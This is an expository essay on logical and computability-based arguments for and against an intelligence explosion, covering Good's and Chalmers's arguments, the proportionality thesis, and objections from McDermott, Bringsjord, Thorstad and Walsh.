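# Logical arguments against a near intelligence explosion, and how they fare against AI forecasts

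## What the singularity claim says and what a logical objection can show

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines designing better machines. Writers often call this "the singularity", although mathematicians use that word more strictly, for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Philosophers, logicians and AI researchers have argued since then over whether an explosion could happen, whether anyone has good reason to expect one, and how soon it might come.

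Some critics of the singularity claim think logic has already settled the question. In *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), a Mind Matters podcast interview, Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and logic laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called the intelligence explosion "a mathematical impossibility". Forecasters, meanwhile, publish dates by which they expect AI systems to automate AI research. Bringsjord's argument, if correct, rules out an explosion whatever trends the forecasters measure, but it gives them no reason to change their forecasts if he has misapplied the mathematics. Others hold positions in between. For example, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable.

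### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning that nearly everyone still uses. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

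In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the step that makes the process repeat. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers added the condition that every machine does what it is capable of doing. The argument shows only that each machine can design a better one, and it might not do so.

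Good also attached a proviso and a date, both of which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reproduced in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The proviso was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Chalmers and Walsh both omit when they quote the passage. Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Good's missed date counts against his judgement of how quickly people would build the first ultraintelligent machine, but not against his claim about what such a machine would do next, which had no date.

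### Intelligence explosion, speed explosion, singularity

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "singularity" for several different events. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) gave them separate names. He defined a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. An intelligence explosion is rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, while an intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computational resources, and it becomes a speed singularity if the increase is infinite.

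The argument for a speed explosion is separate from Good's. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level AI systems then take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After n doublings, the elapsed time t is 4 − 4/2ⁿ years and the speed is 2ⁿ times the original. This multiple equals 4/(4 − t), which has no finite value at t = 4.

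Growth of this shape is hyperbolic, whereas most people have exponential growth in mind. Walsh compared the functions 1/(1 − t) and 2ᵗ. The hyperbolic function reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999 and is undefined at t = 1. The exponential function equals 2 at t = 1 and stays finite at every later date. Since many proponents argue only for exponential growth, the event they predict is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

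Both Hutter and Chalmers expect physics to rule out the infinite version, and neither thinks this matters much. Chalmers argues that the two kinds of explosion could still push speed and intelligence to the limits physics sets, and that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. So an objector who proves that nothing grows to infinity has refuted the strict singularity but not the intelligence explosion. In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord presented Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction that ends in an infinite gap between machines and people, but Good's passage requires only a very large gap.

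Greater speed also doesn't always bring greater intelligence. Hutter imagined a world that consists entirely of games of tic-tac-toe, where the aim is to win or, failing that, to avoid losing. Programs can easily learn an optimal strategy by playing against themselves. Once they have, making them a million times faster would let them finish more games per second but not play any better, so that world can have a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion. Vinge, who believed in the singularity, similarly doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

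Chess also has an optimal strategy (search every line of play to the end of the game), but it is out of reach in practice, so players can keep improving without ever arriving at it. Hutter used chess to show how much the appearance of an explosion depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose perfect play counts as intelligence 1 and the best program at each time t scores t. The score then rises steadily as t approaches 1. But if each score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), the scores of the same programs go to infinity at t = 1. Hutter doubted that any real explosion would accompany this one, and his doubt seems right, because the programs have not changed. Walsh noted a milder version of this effect, in which exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

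The theory of ideal agents raises the same issue for intelligence in general. Hutter described a formal measure that gives every agent a score between zero and one, based on its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. The maximum belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can fully implement. This upper bound alone rules out only infinite intelligence on this measure, although Hutter conceded that, at face value, it makes an explosion impossible. Whether it does rule out an explosion depends on how far humans are below the maximum. Hutter doubted that we are close to it but could not rule that out.

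### The logic behind the objections

The objections rely mainly on five ideas from logic and from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid deductive argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. For example, suppose someone argues that everything that plays chess can design computers, that this phone plays chess, and that this phone can therefore design computers. The argument is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false.

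A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which rule applies next. A machine that adds one to a number in tally marks needs only two rules. If it reads a mark, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a mark and stops. If it starts on the leftmost of three marks, it stops with four on the tape. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A faster computer gets the same answers sooner. People in this debate call a system Turing-level if it can compute only what a Turing machine can, and super-Turing if it can compute something more.

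The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is the standard example of a task that no Turing machine can do. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. Turing proved that no single program can answer correctly for every program and input. If such a program, H, existed, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D would then loop for ever if H answered yes, and stop if H answered no. When run on its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

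As Walsh observed, no improvement in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. But the result rules out only a single method that works for all programs. People and machines can still settle the question for one program after another, as anyone can for the tally machine above.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a fixed, finite set of instructions, such as those for long multiplication. Mathematicians widely accept the thesis, but it is not a theorem, because "following instructions" is too informal a notion to use in a proof. Hutter assumed a much bolder "strong/physical form" of the thesis, in which a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind and body, though he thought this assumption was seldom essential to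 his discussion. Some of the objectors accept the claim about instructions but reject the claim about nature, which is a consistent position.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved by Kurt Gödel in 1931, is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every step. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for elementary arithmetic, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. For the usual axioms for whole numbers, Gödel showed how to build an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when those axioms do not prove it. If the axioms prove only truths, they cannot prove G, because a proof would make G false. G is therefore true, so the axioms cannot refute it either. Adding G as a new axiom makes G provable, but the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorem therefore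 applies to each system separately, and it does not show that any one sentence is unprovable in all of them.

None of these results is about intelligence, so using one as an objection requires further premises. The argument usually runs roughly as follows: (1) no Turing machine can do X; (2) every AI system is at most a Turing machine; (3) an intelligence explosion requires an AI system that does X; so there will be no intelligence explosion. The argument is valid, and premise 1 is mathematically proven. The doubt about its soundness concerns premises 2 and 3, which mathematics does not guarantee.

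### Four conclusions an objector may draw

Even a good objection may support less than its author hopes. Critics of the intelligence explosion reach at least four different conclusions:

- An explosion is impossible. This is Bringsjord's position.
- Nobody has shown that an explosion is coming. The philosopher David Thorstad takes this line: Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".
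- A given method will not produce one. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, cut a bigger claim down to this size. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith had argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown it to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, and had not shown it to be logically impossible.
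- An explosion is not near. It may still come, in a century or in five.

The conclusions are easy to confuse. In his short paper, Walsh sets out to explain why a singularity (he means runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence) "might not be close", then promises strong arguments against its possibility, then calls it improbable, and ends with reasons why we might never witness it. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

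The strongest objection is that an intelligence explosion is impossible, which would also mean that it is not near. But an explosion that is not near could still be possible, and a lack of proof that one is coming does not show that it is impossible or distant. In 1992 a sceptic could have said, correctly, that the available evidence did not show a proof of Fermat's last theorem to be on its way. Mathematicians had been failing to find one for more than three centuries. That would not have justified concluding that a proof was impossible or far off. Andrew Wiles, who had been working on the theorem largely in secret, announced a proof in June 1993 and repaired a gap in it the following year. Likewise, if Thorstad is right that the growth assumptions lack support, forecasters should be less confident, but they have not learned that an intelligence explosion is distant.

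The lack of an impossibility proof does not support the forecast either. Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* as the "yes" side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord. He argued that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition non-computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting proof has. He inferred that there is no *logical* reason to think AI will never match human intelligence. This removes one kind of obstacle but leaves open whether anybody will succeed.

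An objection to a singularity happening soon can be a poor reason to think it will never happen. Chalmers defended his premises on a scale of centuries. When critics pointed to how far the AI of the day was from human ability, he replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this distance might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but gave little reason to doubt it within centuries.

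Theorems raise a different problem. The halting theorem, for example, contains no variable for time. An argument that uses it to show that no machine will ever trigger an intelligence explosion also implies that no machine will do so by 2030. But if the argument fails, say because an explosion does not require a machine that solves the halting problem, the theorem gives no reason to add even ten years to the forecast.

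A timeless result can bear on dates in one other way, when combined with a premise about rates. Suppose a proof shows that some necessary step in building a better AI takes at least 10³⁰ operations. On a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and never gets faster, the step would take at least 32,000 years or so. If the machine's speed doubles every year, the minimum falls to about fifteen years. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about hardware, which cannot be derived from logic alone.

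## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

After summarising Good's reasoning, Chalmers built a longer argument with numbered premises, and this is the version that Bringsjord and other logical critics have attacked. It uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

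1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

The argument is valid. If there will be AI, and AI leads to AI+, and AI+ leads to AI++, then there will be AI++. It remains valid with its qualifications, because the conclusion assumes that there are no defeaters at any stage and allows as much time as the three premises combined. A critic therefore has to deny a premise. Chalmers hoped that critics would say which one, but by his own count only three of the seven outright sceptics who contributed to a 2012 journal symposium on his article engaged with his arguments in detail.

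### The time clauses and the defeaters

The argument could be sound even if no explosion is near. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s. If AI took 200 years to arrive and each later step took 50, AI++ would arrive after 300 years and the conclusion would still be true. Somebody who expects no AI until the 2090s can accept all three premises. In 2010 Chalmers said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

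The time limits rule out some slower routes to AI++. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but not to AI++, which is as far above today's geniuses as they are above mice.

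A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguished situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, from motivational ones. For example, people might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But cadets and staff he spoke with at West Point doubted that the US government would prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

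The definition of a defeater has to be narrow, because if anything that prevented an explosion counted, the conclusion would amount to "there will be AI++ unless there isn't". A machine's choice not to design a better one counts as a defeater, but its inability to do so would be a counterexample to premise 3. Chalmers admitted that a shortage of resources could count as either. So showing that a lack of electricity would stop an explosion might refute premise 3, or might only identify a defeater that the argument already allows for.

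### Premise 1: machines as intelligent as people

Chalmers's main support for premise 1 is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would count as AI. Every other organ seems to be a system of parts that obey physical laws, and he saw no reason to treat the brain differently. For this argument he defined intelligence as intelligent behaviour, so an emulation that produced the right outputs would qualify even if it had no consciousness or real understanding.

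The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can match the human mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, and he also pointed out that premise 1 does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some physical process that no program can reproduce, engineers might build a machine that uses the same process. He took more seriously the objection that something nonphysical, which nobody could emulate or build, affects what the brain does. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled.

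He acknowledged that his dates for emulation were guesses. In his 2012 reply, he thought scientists would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a century after that for the body and its surroundings.

The second argument for premise 1 is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two researchers on the future of AI, examined a difficulty with this argument. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, all intelligent observers would live on a planet where it had evolved. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Animals such as octopuses, which evolved a degree of intelligence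 separately, are better evidence. According to *Introduction* (Awret 2012), the symposium's opening essay, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet. Chalmers nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role from then on.

### Premise 2: from AI to AI+

Chalmers called a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Once somebody has produced AI by an extendible method, AI+ follows more or less by definition. But the claim that AI will come from such a method needs evidence.

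Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving babies does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past some point, making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, because emulation is the main support for premise 1. If emulation worked and every other approach failed, there would be AI but no clear route to AI+. Chalmers answered that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large clusters, would help researchers find an extendible method. That seems plausible, but having emulations does not guarantee that the research would succeed.

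Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. Programmers can improve nearly every program they write, and Chalmers expected researchers to be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it had produced AI. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, reports that Walsh used this passage as an example of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. The distinction is a good one, but it does little to weaken premise 2, because human researchers can make the improvements instead of the machine, and they have decades to do it. The distinction matters more for premise 3, where the machines do the designing.

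The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) made a formal objection to premise 2. He claimed a theorem, which he stated informally, that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right and McDermott's theorem applies, premise 2 loses its support.

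The theorem applies only to extendible methods as McDermott formally defines them. His definition requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time (the number of steps allowed for P), every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP. No human can do this, so a machine need not do it to be more intelligent than any human. The theorem may be correct, but it concerns a much stronger kind of method than premise 2 requires.

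McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. He expected more intelligent systems to keep finding better methods, rather than any one method to lead all the way to AI++.

### Premise 3: from AI+ to AI++

The case for premise 3 is Good's reasoning in a stricter form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. For every later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers then argued:

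- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
- For every n above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If the sequence continues for ever, some system in it will be AI++.

This is a proof by mathematical induction. The existence of AI₁ is the first case, and the claim about AIₙ and AIₙ₊₁ takes the argument from each case to the next.

That guarantee depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". In his 2012 reply, he restated it as the claim that, within a certain class of systems, a designer that is more intelligent by an amount δ can design systems that are also more intelligent by δ.

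He also gave a version with ratios, which makes it easier to see how the induction works. Let G(x) be the score of system x on some measure of ability, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x can create. The thesis then states that if G(a) is greater than G(b),

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine scores 1.1 times as much as people do, so the best machine it can build must score at least 1.1 times as much as the best machine people can build, or at least 121. That machine can build one that scores at least 133.1, and so on. If δ now stands for the ratio 1.1, generation n scores at least δⁿ times as much as people do.

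The thesis alone does not imply an explosion. If the best machine that people could build scored only 90, the same inequality implies that this machine could build nothing better than 81, and its successor nothing better than 72.9, so each generation would be worse than the last. An explosion also requires that people can build something more capable than themselves, which is why the argument needs premises 1 and 2.

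The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ requires 100 times the human score, gains of 10% per generation will reach it in 49 generations, and gains of 4.7% in about 100. But the induction doesn't establish how long a generation takes. To fit into 30 years, 49 generations would have to average about seven months each. Chalmers therefore needed another premise to justify "soon after", that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

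The argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which some critics deny exists, because G could be something narrower, such as programming ability. But people would care about an explosion in programming ability mainly because of what came with it, perhaps better science or more dangerous weapons. So Chalmers added a premise that large enough gains in G bring gains in some other ability that matters. He called the possible failure of this premise a correlation obstacle and left open how closely such abilities are correlated.

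### McDermott's shrinking gains

McDermott objected to premise 3 in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), arguing that endless improvement need not reach any given level. If the increases shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit.

For example, suppose the first machine scores 10 points more than its human designers, the next gains 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The total gain is 19.375 points after five generations and about 19.98 after ten, and it never passes 20. If the gains are instead percentages of the previous score, the limit is about 21% above the human score. Either way, the machines can keep improving forever without anything like an explosion.

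Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each AIₙ₊₁ to be more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Infinitely many steps of at least that size will pass any limit. In the example, δ is 10 points, so a machine that gains only 5 does not count as AI₂, and the sequence stops at AI₁.

This reply shows that the argument is valid, but not that it is sound. If real gains ran 10, 5, 2.5, the claim that every AIₙ leads to an AIₙ₊₁ would be false at the first step. Defining AI₂ as a machine at least 10 points better than AI₁ does not ensure that AI₁ can build one. The real disagreement between the two men is over whether a step of size δ is always available, as the proportionality thesis claims. As Chalmers said, McDermott's mathematics gives no reason to think that gains will shrink, but Chalmers's definitions don't give any reason to rule that out.

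Walsh's reason, given in 2016, was that most AI systems had shown diminishing returns, with easy progress at first and great difficulty later. This is an empirical claim and needs checking against newer systems. He added that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system will never do more than double its intelligence. That is true only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level, because the total gain can approach twice the first gain.

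Shrinking gains do not always add up to a limited total either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) pointed out that improvements of 1/n on the nth pass round the loop add up without bound. If the nth gain is 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on. The first two are the same as before, but the total now passes 20 at the fourth generation and eventually passes every number. A fixed minimum step is therefore enough for unlimited growth but not necessary for it. Growth of this kind could still be useless in practice, since a total gain of even 100 points would take more than 12,000 generations.

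A limit can also be very high. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 99% of the one before, the gains add up to 1,000 points, so a system that starts with a score of 100 would approach 1,100. McDermott's objection therefore needs a premise about how quickly the gains shrink, which can't be established by mathematics alone.

### The obstacles Chalmers conceded

Chalmers listed three "structural obstacles" to an explosion and admitted he had no conclusive argument against them. Human intelligence might be close to the highest level possible. Higher levels might exist but be out of reach for designers like us, as in the example where people could build nothing better than 90. Or returns might diminish, which he thought was perhaps the most serious obstacle.

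He said it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible level. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) expresses the opposite doubt, that there may be too little headroom above the human level for more than a few degrees of exponential improvement. Nobody has measured the headroom, so both are judgements of plausibility. Ord added that self-improvement could stop well below any absolute limit, for instance at the best that neural networks can do or because the first AI in the series had some built-in weakness.

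On diminishing returns, Chalmers argued that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by more than 10%. As evidence, he suggested that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

Thorstad made two objections to this example. First, it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the thesis holds over many generations. Second, the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Thorstad said that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the example, because it is not obvious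 that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his advantage over the average person was small. These objections seem right, and they remove the one historical case that Chalmers gave for the proportionality thesis, though they do not refute the thesis itself.

As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if intelligence soon stopped rising, speed and numbers could produce something close to AI++, such as a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. This would transform the world, but he had stipulated earlier that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. The fallback therefore supports a speed explosion but, strictly speaking, leaves premise 3 unproven.

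In 2012 Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. This may be slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, according to Awret, argued that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. That argument is a direct challenge to the thesis.

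Later work has brought the thesis closer to a testable claim. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion requires, among other conditions, that AI systems improve themselves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers can at least try to estimate both rates. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) offers another formal challenge, besides McDermott's and Bringsjord's. It argues that a machine must be more intelligent than its successor, on a certain formal measure, if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful about mathematics. If that measure captured what matters in a designer, the proportionality thesis would fail at the first generation.

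### The superteacher

One objection came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, and Chalmers turned it into a parody of Good's argument. Let a superteacher be someone we teach to be a better teacher than any now living. Training teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. This would set off a "teaching explosion" that would leave the results of present-day education far behind.

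Hardly anybody expects this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. The parody does not show that the form is invalid, since we can easily suggest which of its premises are false. Chalmers doubted that anyone knows how to train a superteacher. He also doubted the proportionality thesis for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain must eventually limit what any pupil can learn.

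A defender of Good can answer that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while AI designers can change the whole machine. This is a fair answer to the worry about brain capacity, but it does not show that a designer who is 10% better will design a machine that is 10% better at designing. Showing that would take evidence about AI research, because the argument has the same form for teaching as for AI design.

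The table gives the kind of evidence that could establish each premise and the main formal objections to it.

| Premise | Evidence that could establish it | Formal objections |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There will be AI | Brain research showing that people can emulate the brain, or a machine that matches people across the board | Lucas and Penrose's arguments from Gödel's theorem |
| 2. AI leads to AI+ | Continued gains when researchers extend the method that produced AI | McDermott's theorem about P and NP |
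| 3. AI+ leads to AI++ | Measurements over several generations of how much a better designer improves the next design | McDermott's shrinking gains; Bringsjord's claim that no Turing-level machine can create a super-Turing one; the argument about knowing a successor's code in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* |

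## Can a computer build a machine of a higher computational class?

Bringsjord mainly objects to the step in Good's argument where one machine creates a more intelligent one. In the Mind Matters interview, he said the mathematics of computation shows that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". He called this an elementary fact that Turing knew full well.

The levels are classes of computing power. A machine's class depends on which problems it can solve given unlimited time, so its speed makes no difference. A machine with a fixed memory, such as a lift controller, belongs to a low class. It can't check whether an arbitrarily long row of brackets has as many closing as opening ones, because the count eventually outgrows its memory. A Turing machine can, because its tape is unlimited. A machine that could determine whether any given computer program eventually halts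 would belong to a higher, super-Turing class. Nobody has built such a machine or knows whether one is physically possible.

Bringsjord used this idea against Chalmers in the 2012 symposium. Combining Chalmers's summary of the argument with Bringsjord's remarks in the interview gives roughly the following:

1. The AI systems that people build will be Turing-level.
2. No Turing-level machine can create a super-Turing machine.
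3. So every machine in a chain that starts with such an AI will be Turing-level.
4. AI++ would have to be super-Turing.
5. So no such chain will ever reach AI++.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny step 1, 2 or 4. If the argument is sound, at least one of Chalmers's premises is false, though we can't tell from the argument which one. Chalmers also reports a secondary argument that people are super-Turing and AI is not, so AI can never reach even the human level. If this second argument is sound, the equivalence premise is false.

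### What the theorem proves

Step 2 rests on Turing's proof that no ordinary program can solve the halting problem. Suppose an ordinary program, P, could print the text of another program, H, that correctly answers every halting question. A program that ran P until it printed H, and then ran H on the question, would be an ordinary program that solves the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no program can print a working H.

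More generations don't help. If P prints Q, Q prints R and R prints H, a single program can run all of them in turn. The same is true of a thousand generations, provided the first program determines all the others without outside help. Bringsjord is therefore right that a computer can't get around a limit on what it can compute by writing a cleverer program.

But "create" could mean describe, program or build. A Turing-level machine can easily *describe* a super-Turing one. In 1939 Turing described an ordinary machine that can consult an "oracle" for answers it cannot compute itself, and any word processor can store that description. The theorem concerns *programming* such a machine. Whether a computer with robot arms could *build* one depends on what materials nature supplies, which computability theory doesn't cover.

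### Chess, mice and Einstein

Chalmers objected to step 4, arguing that people don't ordinarily use "intelligence" to mean computational class. If people are Turing-level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. He found nothing in Bringsjord's argument to suggest that any human is close to the top of the class.

The definition of AI++ strengthens this reply because it uses the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human as its measure. If people are Turing-level, one gap of that size already fits within the Turing-level class, so the size of the gap doesn't make a higher class necessary. This doesn't prove that there is room for a second such gap above us, but Chalmers had already conceded that this question was open, and the halting theorem doesn't help answer it.

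A programmer can write a chess program that plays far better than she does, even though it can't compute anything that she couldn't compute in principle. The program belongs to the same computational class as a programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory, and with enough paper she could work out each of its moves by following its instructions by hand. If the program examines ten million positions a second for three seconds, and she needs a minute for each position, one move would take her 57 years without sleep.

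Bringsjord would probably not accept chess as a test. In the interview he set it aside because a fixed algorithm solves the game completely, whereas most of what we praise in human thinking has no known algorithm that always succeeds. That is a fair point about chess, but step 4 depends on the stronger claim that no algorithm *exists* for some ability AI++ must have, which doesn't follow from nobody knowing one.

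Two of his examples illustrate the difference. In the same Mind Matters interview, he said machines had no chance of solving this puzzle: Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, so how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? (They have eight and the seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) He also said a machine could not write a coherent 500-word story from one opening sentence, except by plagiarism. Language models now solve puzzles like this and write stories on request, whatever the stories' quality. They run on Turing-level computers, as the systems of 2022 did, so computational class wasn't what limited the earlier systems.

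No physical computer is a full Turing machine, because none has an endless tape. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold at most about 10³¹ bits. Since a laptop's memory is also finite, it strictly belongs to the same low class as the lift controller. Classes of computing power are useful for proving theorems about problems of unlimited size, but they are a poor guide to which of two finite machines is more intelligent.

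### Halting questions up to a fixed length

Machines in the same class can differ even in how well they do on the halting problem. There are 2,097,150 programs (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰) that take no input and are at most 20 bits long. Each one either stops or runs for ever, so a correct table of the answers exists, and a computer with that table in its memory could answer every halting question up to 20 bits by looking it up. A correct table also exists for every other maximum length. A machine with the table for 1,000 bits would answer vastly more halting questions than a machine with the table for 20, and both would be Turing-level.

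A correct table exists for each length, but Turing's theorem rules out a single program that prints the correct table for every length. Anyone who had such a program could find out whether any given program halts by measuring that program's length, printing the table for that length and looking up the answer.

This limits a chain of machines that get no outside help. Suppose we score each machine by the greatest length up to which it answers every halting question correctly, and each machine designs a successor with a higher score. The scores can't rise forever, because the whole chain would then amount to the program that Turing proved impossible. On this measure, Bringsjord has a proof that self-improvement eventually stalls.

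This measure is very demanding, though, because a single missing answer spoils a table. Machines could keep collecting individual answers forever, for instance by running every program for longer and longer and recording which ones stop. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the stall to come near the human level, which is low. A well-known version of the task is to find out which Turing machines stop when started on a blank tape, taking the machines in order of their number of "states" (roughly, lines in the table of rules). In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished the case of five states and two symbols. The six-state case is still open.

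### Building from physical parts

Chalmers also disputed step 2, at least if "create" includes building. He argued that an AI able to observe and manipulate non-computational processes in nature could issue a series of computable instructions that led to a super-Turing machine being built.

If there were a crystal that glowed if and only if someone tapped out the text of a program that never stops, a robot running an ordinary program could dig it up and wire it to a computer. Together, the crystal and computer could determine whether any given program stops. The robot would only need to send its motors a finite list of commands, and for every finite list there is an ordinary program that prints it, so no theorem about computability can show that the robot will fail.

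Chalmers said the theorem does apply to an AI that uses only its internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. He concedes slightly too much to Bringsjord, because the inputs might contain answers to halting questions, and an ordinary computer could pass those answers on to its successor. The theorem holds only if a program could have produced the inputs.

The robot would have trouble confirming what it had found. When the crystal stayed dark, the robot could check by running the program until it stopped, but when the crystal glowed, no amount of running would prove that the program would never stop. Human scientists would have the same difficulty, so this is no reason to think that machines in particular could not build such a device.

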